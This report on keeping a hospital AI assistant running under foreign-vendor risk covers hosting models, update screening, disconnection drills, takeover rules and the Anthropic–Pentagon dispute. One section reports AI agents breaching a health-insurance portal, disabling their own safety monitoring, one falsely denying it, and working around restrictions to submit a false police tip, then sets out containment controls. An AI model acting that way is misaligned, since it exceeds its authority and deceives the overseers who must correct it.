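### Four ways to host the assistant

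| Form | Who runs it | Who writes the updates | If the foreign vendor withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | The vendor | The vendor | The service stops |
| Regional cloud with separate staff | The vendor's local subsidiary | The vendor's global teams | The service may continue, if the subsidiary can and will run it alone |
| Vendor's technology run by a local company | The local company | The vendor, with the local company screening them | The service continues but gets no new software |
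| Disconnected operation on site | The customer | The vendor, with the customer carrying them in | The service continues but gets no new software |

Vendors have added controls even to the ordinary public cloud. In *One year on*, Microsoft executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) describe the company's Data Guardian, under which staff living in Europe approve and monitor all remote access by Microsoft engineers to systems that hold European customers' data. Microsoft records each access in a tamper-evident log. If Data Guardian works as they describe, it gives customers better evidence of who looked at their data. But it controls engineers' access, and Microsoft would still decide which software the servers run.

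AWS goes further with its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. AWS's *Design approach*, a paper from before the launch, describes separate sign-in, billing, domain-name and certificate services, which would remove several of the outside calls in the first table. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only EU residents control daily operations, and the service has no critical dependency on infrastructure outside the EU. AWS also says the design lets the cloud "continue operations indefinitely" without a connection to the rest of the world. AWS says an independent audit of these claims is still under way.

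Losing the parent company would also be harder to withstand than losing a connection. AWS's global teams still develop the software, and some operational data, such as internal system metrics, may leave the EU. Sebastian Vogelsang, a critic, asks whether anyone outside the EU could revoke the licences, updates or control planes that the cloud needs (InfoQ, 2026). AWS said in June 2025 that European staff would have independent access to a copy of the source code. That would help, but maintaining the code takes many engineers who know it.

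S3NS, a French venture controlled by Thales, a French defence and electronics company, runs Google's cloud technology. According to Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering*, only S3NS employees operate the service, from data centres in France. Google Cloud says billing for its partner-operated clouds is also separate from its own. In December 2025 S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for cloud services, which includes protection against foreign law. *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (Boero, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the French state has had to use services with this qualification when it puts its most sensitive data in commercial clouds.

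Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* explains how the venture handles updates. When Google releases one, S3NS diverts it to a quarantine environment that contains no customer data. Automated tools open each program file, check it against security criteria and compare its behaviour with that of the previous version. Only then does S3NS admit or refuse it. Google's updates change about five million components a year:

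5,000,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 13,700 a day.

S3NS has nearly 200 employees, so each would have to review about 25,000 components a year. People cannot read changes at that rate, so the protection depends on the automated checks. These should catch a crude change, such as a program that starts contacting an unfamiliar address. They could miss a change that stays inactive until a certain date, much as ordinary testing misses a hidden trigger in a model. Still, S3NS can refuse or delay an update, which customers of the public cloud generally cannot do.

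Screening takes time because, after Google delivers a service, S3NS has to train its staff and assess the security, and the French agency then has to qualify it, according to Futurum's *S3NS & Sovereignty*. S3NS also ties its 18-month roadmap to Google's product planning. Thales expected Vertex AI, Google's platform for building on AI models, to be available on S3NS from the third quarter of 2026. A hospital that plans to rent a Gemini model there should first confirm that it is available.

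Bleu is the equivalent of S3NS for Microsoft's technology. Capgemini and Orange each own half of it, and it has its own operations and security teams and data centres separate from Azure's. *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reports that Bleu became generally available in October 2026 with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year. According to Converge Digest, Orange Business is moving 70% of its internal IT to Bleu but keeping critical data on its own cloud. It made that plan before Bleu had finished the SecNumCloud process, which may explain the split better than distrust of Microsoft's software.

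Microsoft has also arranged a fallback for customers of its public cloud. In 2025 it promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use in an emergency, The Stack reported. That November Delos Cloud (2025), a German subsidiary of the software company SAP, announced two agreements. One is with Bleu, for mutual help in a crisis. The other is with Microsoft, to keep services running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe. It gives Delos the legal right to use the necessary Microsoft code, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running*. Arvato Systems, an IT services company, calls this a theoretical safeguard because moving to Delos would be complex and slow and would not cover every Microsoft service. The move would take too long for a hospital that can book scans by hand for only four hours.

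Disconnected operation avoids the move because the service is already on site. Microsoft (2026) extended its disconnected products in February and lists three parts: Azure Local for infrastructure, Microsoft 365 Local for email and documents, and Foundry Local for AI models. According to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Local Reaches GA With Azure Local*, only "qualified customers" could run large models this way at the time, and Microsoft plans to support the office software until at least 2035.

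French commentators dispute Microsoft's description of such products as sovereign. Belfiore (2026) argues in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* that a July offer from Microsoft and Mistral, which includes a disconnected mode, does not meet the official French definition. Ducellier (2026) accepts in *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local* that on-site AI makes customers more resilient, but thinks it does not resolve their exposure to US law. Whether this exposure matters depends on the threat. Microsoft should have no hospital records to disclose, but an order to stop supplying updates would be just as effective against a disconnected customer.

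### How fast a frozen system ages

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2026) lists both the growing number of vulnerabilities and the risk of a technological cut-off among the dangers it must plan for. Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. Accepting every update lets the hospital's supplier change the system at will, but refusing updates leaves publicly known flaws unpatched.

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, or about 313 a day, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. That is more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers exploit roughly 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has stayed about the same.

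Suppose that one in every 500 of these flaws is in software the hospital's assistant uses, and that the hospital stops updating today. After 90 days it has

313 × 90 ÷ 500 ≈ 56 known, unrepaired flaws.

If each has a 1.4% chance of being one that attackers use, the chance that they use at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁶ ≈ 55%.

| Time without updates | Known flaws | Chance that attackers use at least one |
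|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 | 24% |
| 90 days | 56 | 55% |
| One year | 229 | 96% |

The one in 500 figure is an assumption, and attackers do not choose flaws at random. They prefer widely used software, so the table is probably too optimistic for a hospital that runs mainstream products. An attacker with a working method still needs a way to reach the machine, so disconnection slows the ageing. It does not stop it, because staff still plug in memory sticks and other hospital devices may share the network.

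On-site products need security patches too. Microsoft's critical updates of 9 June 2026 covered Azure Local, the platform underlying its disconnected offering, according to the Centre canadien pour la cybersécurité's *Bulletin de sécurité Microsoft* (2026). In October alone, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 security flaws across its products, more than in any earlier full year, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

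Even a hospital that installs every update will have unfixed flaws in its software, because AI finds flaws faster than people fix them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. This is another reason for network rules that stop strangers from reaching the assistant.

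### Accepting updates without trusting them blindly

A supplier can do great damage by mistake. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, including some in hospitals and airports. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. CESIN (2026), a French association of security managers, still cites the episode as a warning.

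Intruders can use the same route deliberately. In 2020 a Russian intelligence service hid code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature because the intruders had altered the software before SolarWinds signed it.

The hospital can guard against both with a fixed routine:

1. Check the supplier's signature. Check the version number too, so that nobody can pass off an old, flawed version as new.
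2. Install the update on a test machine with no patient data. Run the usual questions with known answers, and watch for connections to new addresses.
3. Sign the update with the hospital's own key. Set the working machines to reject anything that lacks either signature.
4. Update one of the two servers, wait a day, then update the other.
5. Keep the previous version on a separate part of each disk, where a machine can find it even if the new version will not start.

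With the second signature, a supplier's mistake or a stolen supplier key is no longer enough to change the assistant. Testing still has to catch the problem, and a short test could miss it, since the SolarWinds code lay dormant for up to two weeks to avoid notice. Cruzes recommends trying changes first on a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the infrastructure. For a hospital with two servers, a spare machine with the same software is probably close enough.

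Testing also leaves flaws open for longer. On the assumptions above, a hospital that holds each update for a week has about four known flaws open at any time, and about a 6% chance that attackers use at least one of them. Over a year, about three exploited flaws would each stay open for a week. The hospital can watch CISA's public catalogue of flaws that attackers already use, and install the repairs for those within a day or two.

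The hospital should pin its model, which means specifying exactly which file to run, usually by its cryptographic fingerprint, so that nothing newer replaces it automatically. It should keep updating the software around the model, because a newer model can change the medical answers, while a repair to the serving software normally should not. A pinned model becomes easier to trick as people publish new attacks, but the hospital can update the filter in front of it without changing the weights. This separation is harder with a rented model. Some suppliers offer dated versions but eventually retire them, and contractual limits on such changes help only while the supplier honours them.

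A rollback, or return to an earlier version, brings back the old flaws, so the hospital should rely on it for only a few days while someone finds the cause of the problem. A rollback can also fail if the update has converted the database to a format the old version cannot read, so the hospital should back up the database before updating.

None of this helps once the supplier stops sending updates. At level 2 of the 0-to-4 scale in the European Commission's cloud guidance, a service survives a cut-off but loses access to security patches. The guidance's criteria therefore also include whether the provider can develop, test and apply patches without vendors from outside the EU. The hospital can reduce this risk for its serving software by choosing a widely used open-source program, which developers in many countries can repair. Usually only the vendor can repair a proprietary management system.

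### Agents that exceed their authority

OpenAI and Anthropic hold their own weights, write their own deployment software and decide what their agents may do, but agents at both companies did things nobody approved. A hospital that owned every other layer would still face the threat of agents taking unapproved actions.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the government learned of it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

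On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that the company thinks this might be "benign" over-persistence but admits it has no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

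The disclosures are good evidence that a written instruction is not a reliable boundary, but they do not give an incident rate, because neither count comes with the number of tasks that went well. Anthropic judged the impact of its incidents minimal, and many of them happened in tests, where agents had more freedom than a hospital would give them. The hospital still needs limits that hold even if the agent misreads or ignores its instructions.

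The first control is network access. A booking agent needs to reach only the radiology calendar and the part of the records system that holds scan requests, so a firewall on a separate machine can block everything else. The agent then cannot submit anything to an outside website, however it interprets its task. Anthropic responded similarly by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

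Narrow tools limit what the agent can do within the network. A general web browser or command line lets it attempt almost anything, while a tool that accepts only a patient number, a type of scan and a time lets it only make bookings. The calendar can also refuse more than 20 bookings an hour from the agent. A faulty agent that tries to make one booking every two seconds would make 18,000 in a ten-hour night without this limit, but only 200 with it. The agent's credentials also limit what it can do, but they can only enforce distinctions that the calendar supports.

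The logs should come from the calendar, the firewall and the sign-in server, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The agent's own account is not enough, as OpenAI's case of the false denial shows. Someone also has to read the logs. The delays of two months or more in Australia and Philadelphia suggest that even the developers did not spot everything promptly. For the hospital, an automatic alert when the agent tries to reach a forbidden address would be a cheap first step.

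Finally, staff need to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation. The stop control should close the agent's network route and disable its identity, and it should run on a machine the agent can't access. It should also leave a list of half-finished bookings so that staff can complete them by hand. If the control exists only on a foreign supplier's web console, the hospital will lose it in the same cut-off that disables everything else.

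Agents that maintain computer systems are harder to contain because their work requires broad powers. An agent that can change the management system could in principle remove all the limits just described. The hospital can let such an agent prepare changes, which then go through the same testing and signing as a supplier's update. The agent should have no write access to the monitoring.

These limits make an agent less useful, especially for open-ended work as opposed to booking scans. A research agent that must read the web can run in a separate environment without patient records or hospital credentials. It could still cause problems for other people's websites, as Claude did, so it should be able to read pages but not submit forms.

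### The disconnection drill

The hospital cannot be sure which outside connections its assistant makes until it blocks them. For a month before the drill, staff should keep the firewall's record of outgoing connections, which will probably include several that no supplier mentioned. The drill can start on the spare server and, once the spare has passed, move to the live system on a quiet morning.

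1. Write down each function and how long the hospital can do without it.
2. Block every outside link at the firewall, including mobile connections and suppliers' support lines. Keep one person ready to restore them.
3. Try each function every 15 minutes and note when it fails.
4. Restart every machine while the links are still down.
5. Install an update from removable media, then roll it back.
6. Trigger the agent's stop control.
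7. Reconnect, and check whether logs are missing or delayed requests run twice.

The record might look like this, with invented results from an eight-hour drill.

| Function | Tolerable loss | Lasted | Why it failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | One week | Eight hours, but not after a restart | Licence check at start-up | A licence that works offline |
| Scan booking by agent | Four hours | 55 minutes | Sign-in tokens expired | Turn on the standby sign-in server sooner |
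| Safety filter | None while the agent runs | 0 minutes | Rented filter failed open | Local filter |
| Logs | None | Three hours | Local storage filled up | A larger disk |
| Agent stop control | None | 0 minutes | Button on the supplier's website | A switch at the firewall |

In this example, the model itself would have passed a test that didn't include the restart, and the hospital might have kept believing it could run disconnected.

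An eight-hour test will not reveal failures that take months to appear. Certificates, which machines use to prove their identity to each other, expire on a fixed date, as do some licences. Public web certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days. Staff can look for problems caused by these expiry dates by making an isolated copy of the system and moving its clock forward a month at a time. This will not show which chips will wear out, so the hospital has to plan its spares separately.

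A hospital considering a cloud that can supposedly run "indefinitely" while disconnected can ask the vendor the same questions: how long the longest real disconnection test lasted, whether the operators restarted the machines during it, and which functions failed. The hospital should also repeat its own disconnection drill after every major update, since a new version can add calls to outside services.

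## Governance: who owns the supplier and who sets the terms of use

An investor can sell a hosting company over a weekend and bring it under another country's law, while the same staff keep running the same servers. A disconnection drill would not reveal this change. The hospital's protections against it are legal: ownership, contracts, takeover rules and courts. These work well against a supplier that wants more money or less work, but much less well when the supplier's own government has ordered it to break the contract.

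The table gives the main means of control, with judgements about a typical foreign supplier.

| Means | Threats it answers | Under a contrary order from the supplier's government |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and voting rights | Withdrawal, compelled disclosure, unwanted terms | Holds if the new owner moves the company out of that government's reach |
| Screening of takeovers | The same threats from a future owner | Holds, because the foreign buyer never gains control |
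| Permitted-use terms | Unwanted terms | Fails |
| Notice of changes | Unwanted behaviour | Fails if the order takes effect at once or is secret |
| Audit rights | Tampering and disclosure, after the event | Weak, because a secrecy order can keep facts from the auditor |
| Escrow | Withdrawal | Holds only if the order does not also forbid the release |
| Exit terms | Withdrawal, unwanted terms | Copies already delivered remain, but further help stops |
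| Courts | Any breach of the above | Can award damages, but can seldom make a supplier defy its own government |

When an order arrives, the hospital can usually keep what it already holds, but it usually can't count on the supplier for anything the supplier still has to do, such as send a warning or help with a move.

### Ownership, votes and takeovers

Votes matter more than the amount invested, because whoever has the votes appoints the directors. Suppose a founder owns 10 of a supplier's 100 shares, and each of those carries ten votes while the other 90 carry one each. The founder's share of the votes is

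(10 × 10) ÷ (10 × 10 + 90) ≈ 53%.

If a fund owns 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of the supplier, the fund controls the supplier with about 26% of the capital. The hospital should therefore ask who can replace the supplier's directors, and then ask the same about each parent company.

A government has more options. It can buy the supplier, or hold a "golden share" that gives it a veto over decisions such as a sale, though the EU's highest court has struck down several such shares as barriers to investment. It can also screen takeovers. Anyone buying a company in a sensitive sector must then notify the government, which can approve the purchase, attach conditions or refuse.

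In May 2026 the Netherlands refused to let the American IT company Kyndryl buy Solvinity, an Amsterdam company that hosts the platform behind DigiD. Millions of people use DigiD to log in when they file tax returns or deal with health insurers, pension funds and local councils. Kyndryl had announced the €100 million deal in November 2025. DutchNews' *US tech firm drops takeover bid for DigiD operator Solvinity* (2026) reports that the plan alarmed MPs and security experts because it would have brought DigiD's data within reach of the CLOUD Act. The US government could also have gained the power to shut DigiD down, according to Nieuws.nl's *Solvinity-verkoop* (2026). The sale would have created threats of both disclosure and withdrawal even if the servers had stayed where they were.

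The Dutch competition authority (ACM) cleared Kyndryl's acquisition of Solvinity in February. ACM's *Concerns about acquisition of Solvinity are not related to competition* leaves the security questions to the investment screening bureau, BTI. Parliament wanted the government to move DigiD elsewhere before the sale, according to CSIS's *The Kyndryl-Solvinity Case*. Officials also tried to solve the problem by contract, and a Tweede Kamer document describes talks with both companies about extra measures on data security, control and continuity. According to Nieuws.nl, Kyndryl came to parliament to give assurances but could guarantee only that it would do its best. An American company probably could not honestly have offered more, as Microsoft's testimony in France had shown.

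Willemijn Aerdts, the junior minister for the digital economy, banned the takeover on BTI's advice. She told parliament that she had serious indications the companies were about to complete it. CSIS calls this the first time BTI had stopped an American buyer. Kyndryl complained in its *Media statement* (2026) that "politicization" had overshadowed the benefits for Dutch citizens. It is hard to judge how close the contract talks came to a solution, because the Dutch authorities say nothing in public about such reviews unless they end in a complete ban, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). The government published no reasoned decision even for this ban, as the lawyers Prompers and Coleman of Linklaters point out.

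Solvinity objected to the ban and asked a Rotterdam court to suspend it. The court refused in July because the company could await the outcome of its objection without irreversible harm, according to Hart van Nederland's *Rechtbank laat verbod op overname DigiD-beheerder in stand* (2026). DutchNews reports that the judge told Aerdts to consider a lighter measure than a full ban. By August Kyndryl had abandoned the purchase. On 3 December Nieuws.nl reported that the company behind Solvinity had gone to court against the ban. In Dutch law such an appeal normally follows a rejected objection, so Aerdts had presumably upheld her decision. The ban therefore stands during the appeal, and the owners will need another buyer even if they win.

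The ban kept out one foreign owner but did not give the Dutch state control. Prompers and Coleman note that Vitruvian, a British private-equity firm, has owned most of Solvinity since 2014. The Netherlands had no screening law for telecoms until 2020 and no general one until 2023, so nobody reviewed that purchase under either. According to a claim in a Hart van Nederland headline, the state had a chance to buy Solvinity and declined.

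For now the government relies on its contract with Solvinity, which runs until August 2028. Aerdts (2026) told parliament in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts* that strict terms oblige the company to guarantee DigiD's availability and security. The government plans to award the next contract under defence and security procurement rules, which let it exclude bidders from countries whose laws could force access to Dutch data.

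A hospital cannot stop a supplier from being taken over, but it can ask for a change-of-control clause, which lets it leave if the supplier gets a new owner. The clause should cover parent companies and define control by voting power. It should also require enough notice before the sale closes for the hospital to switch suppliers. If the hospital needs six weeks to replace its identity provider, 30 days' notice leaves it dependent on the new owner for at least 12 days.

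### Terms to agree before anything goes wrong

Permitted-use terms set out what the customer may do with the system. The hospital should check that they allow medical use and that the supplier cannot change them during the contract without the hospital's agreement.

Notice of changes gives the hospital time to test a new model or software version. If testing takes three weeks and fixing any problems takes two, the hospital needs at least 35 days' notice. It also needs the right to stay on the old version until it has finished, because otherwise the change could take effect before the problems are fixed.

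Audit rights let the hospital, or an independent auditor, inspect records such as access logs and the list of subcontractors. An audit can show only after the fact that a support engineer opened patient records, but suppliers tend to be more careful when they expect an inspection.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds a copy of the supplier's source code and releases it to the customer after an agreed event. Microsoft's promise to keep code in Switzerland for emergencies resembles this. Ordinary escrow agreements mainly cover the supplier's bankruptcy, so the hospital should add suspension by government order as a release event. For an AI system, the deposit should also include the model weights, the settings and instructions for building the software. Once a year, an engineer who has never seen the system should try to build it from the deposit.

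US export rules can also undermine escrow. They can apply to American software abroad, so an order could forbid the escrow agent from releasing the software as well as the supplier from providing its service. A licence to hold and run a copy from the first day is therefore safer than a right to receive one during a crisis.

Exit terms cover the format in which the supplier returns data, how long and at what price it keeps serving a departing customer, and when it deletes its own copies. If the hospital exports its records and settings every month, it already holds part of what the supplier has promised to return. The hospital should also read the clause on force majeure, meaning events outside a party's control. Many such clauses excuse a supplier that stops service because of a government order, so the hospital would get no damages.

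### The dispute over two forbidden uses

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was unusual because the customer, a government, had far more power than its supplier but still could not get the terms it wanted.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national-security work that they reached through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but it always excluded two uses:

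- Mass surveillance of Americans.
- Lethal autonomous warfare, in which the system itself could identify a target and launch a strike.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these exclusions in Claude Gov, and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told him that the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production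 Act to compel it to provide the service without restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two separate laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code applies to national-security systems and concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

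Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Even a customer that large, with other vendors ready to supply it, allowed itself that long to replace one model. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition, while Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A hospital cannot make such a threat, so it would need transition help written into its exit terms.

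### The fear that Anthropic would alter the model

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. The table lists the Pentagon's concerns alongside Anthropic's answers, as the two courts report them.

| The Pentagon's concern | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation | It cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model |
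| Claude could degrade as Anthropic adds new data | A deployed model is static, and any change requires a whole new model |
| Anthropic could poison the next version | The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before approving it |
| Built-in restrictions could make Claude refuse a lawful task | Claude Gov's monitoring cannot intervene, and Anthropic promptly fixed refusals at a health agency using the commercial version |
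| A supplier that can restrict a system in this way can "manipulate" it | Congress was aiming at hostile actors, not at open contract terms |

Anthropic answered the first concern well enough that the Pentagon stopped pressing it. On 17 March, Michael said under oath that Anthropic would probably alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government had conceded that real-time access was not its "true concern".

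The worry about updates is harder to dismiss, because a hidden trigger can survive ordinary testing. But every AI vendor the Pentagon could have chosen poses the same risk, and the Pentagon can keep the old version if it distrusts the new one. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the "kill switch" concern and said the remaining concern was that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

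The Pentagon's best argument was that it might need Anthropic's permission during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a forbidden use. Anthropic has no technical switch, but that does not help an officer who needs permission urgently. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) about the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the two exclusions.

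### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider bans on 26 March, and ruled on the merits on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused the statute. She read the statute as concerning covert sabotage, and said a vendor does not become an adversary by "stubbornly" insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Lin rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

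She gave weight to officials' actions as well as their written statements. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, and upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, No. 26-1049, 2026). Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. Lin had described what seems to be the same dispute as a question that an Anthropic executive had asked another contractor, after which Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection. The majority also rejected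 the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions about regulation.

The decisive question was whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The majority looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On that reading, "manipulating" a product could simply mean controlling it skilfully. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the Act as directed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority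 for relying on a dictionary over Congress's own account of the threats.

The courts split partly because the Washington court applied a broader statute, which covers "any person" rather than an "adversary". They also disagreed about the security rationale. Lin thought it was a pretext, while the majority thought the Pentagon had ample support for it and deserved deference. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

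On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the full court reverses this panel too, Anthropic remains shut out of the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 Act, even though Lin struck down the parallel designation and the wider bans.

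The ruling may affect customers who have never dealt with the Pentagon. Anthropic told Lin's court that the US government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Any American supplier that hopes for military contracts now has a strong reason to drop restrictions the government opposes. A foreign customer that chose a supplier because of those restrictions should check whether its contract includes them or they appear only in a policy the supplier can change.

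### What a ban on disabling a system achieves

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), dated 5 June 2026, covers the use of multiple vendors, unapproved changes to deployed systems, and contract termination, all of which the dispute had made urgent.

Using several vendors protects the Pentagon better than it protects a European hospital. Three American suppliers have different owners and terms, so the Pentagon can replace one that refuses a contract clause. A US government order could stop all three from serving the hospital at once, but the Pentagon has little reason to fear such an order.

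A ban on unapproved changes matters more when the vendor runs the model on its own servers, because nothing else stops the vendor from altering or disabling the model within minutes. If the customer has a static copy on its own machines, as with Claude Gov, the vendor cannot change that copy, so the ban matters mainly for the next version.

Such a ban still makes an unapproved change a breach of contract, which the customer can prove if it has logs or a fingerprint of the approved file. It also gives cautious employees at the vendor a reason to refuse a manager's instruction to make such a change, and it makes termination easier to justify. The threat of termination makes the ban credible, but only if the customer has an alternative to the vendor.

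But a contractual ban cannot stop an intruder who has stolen the vendor's credentials, or a faulty update sent by mistake. The vendor's government can also still order the vendor to do to other customers what it forbids vendors to do to the government. One week after the date of NSPM-11, the US government ordered Fable and Mythos suspended for foreign nationals. A customer that fears such an order should remove the vendor's access. If it cannot, it should fall back on a contractual ban.

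### Whether contracts are worthless in a crisis

Sceptics can argue that a hospital might do better to spend money on servers than on lawyers, because a contract may fail when the hospital needs it most. The June order overrode every foreign customer's contract within 90 minutes, and Kyndryl could promise the Dutch parliament only its best efforts.

The objection is right about foreign governments. Suppose that dropping the hospital early would save a supplier €300,000, that the contract sets a penalty of €1 million, and that the supplier sees a 60% chance of having to pay. Its expected penalty is

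0.6 × €1,000,000 = €600,000,

which is twice the saving, so it keeps its word. Under US export-control law, however, wilful violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each and up to 20 years in prison for the individuals responsible. No hospital can negotiate a penalty that outweighs prison for the supplier's executives.

But most trouble with suppliers does not involve a government. A supplier that wants to retire an old model, raise a price or sell itself to a competitor makes roughly the calculation above, and a good contract changes the result. Many suppliers cap their liability at a year's fees, so the hospital should check that the cap is higher than what the supplier would save by leaving. If the hospital pays €200,000 a year, a cap at that level would reduce the €1 million penalty to €200,000.

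The Pentagon dispute is evidence that contract terms have force. Anthropic could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, so the department could have ignored the contract's two exclusions if they had no force. Instead, it spent months trying to remove them, then went to court to defend its decision to bar Anthropic as a supplier after the company refused. The example is limited because both sides were subject to the same courts. A Dutch hospital, by contrast, could sue an American supplier and win damages without ever getting its service back.

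Courts can sometimes block the order within weeks. Anthropic won its first injunction in San Francisco 17 days after suing, though the Washington court took 200 days to rule, and it ruled against the company. The supplier is usually better placed than a foreign customer to bring such a case, so a clause that obliges it to challenge orders affecting the hospital is worth having. Even 17 days, however, would be too long to wait for scan bookings.

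The hospital also needs contracts to obtain the things that remain usable after an order. The supplier will not provide offline licences, monthly exports, copies of the weights or a say over encryption keys unless a clause requires it. The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it should ask for these then, before it asks for penalties.

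## How European governments score control

Checking a supplier's owners, encryption keys, subcontractors and exit terms takes more lawyers and engineers than most hospitals employ. European governments have started doing part of this checking for buyers by rating cloud services. The ratings matter for AI because most organisations host their models, records and sign-in systems in the cloud.

### Eight objectives and five levels

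The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) assesses a cloud service against eight objectives, each with a weight in the final score. The table matches these objectives to the six layers, but only approximately, because several objectives cover more than one layer.

| Objective | What it covers | Main layers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Control of the provider, takeover risk, EU finance and jobs | Governance | 15% |
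| Legal and jurisdictional | Foreign laws and orders that could reach the service | Governance | 10% |
| Data and AI | Keys, access records, place of processing, origin of AI models | Data, models | 10% |
| Operational | Whether EU staff can run, support and move the service | Deployment | 15% |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware, firmware and software | Compute, deployment | 20% |
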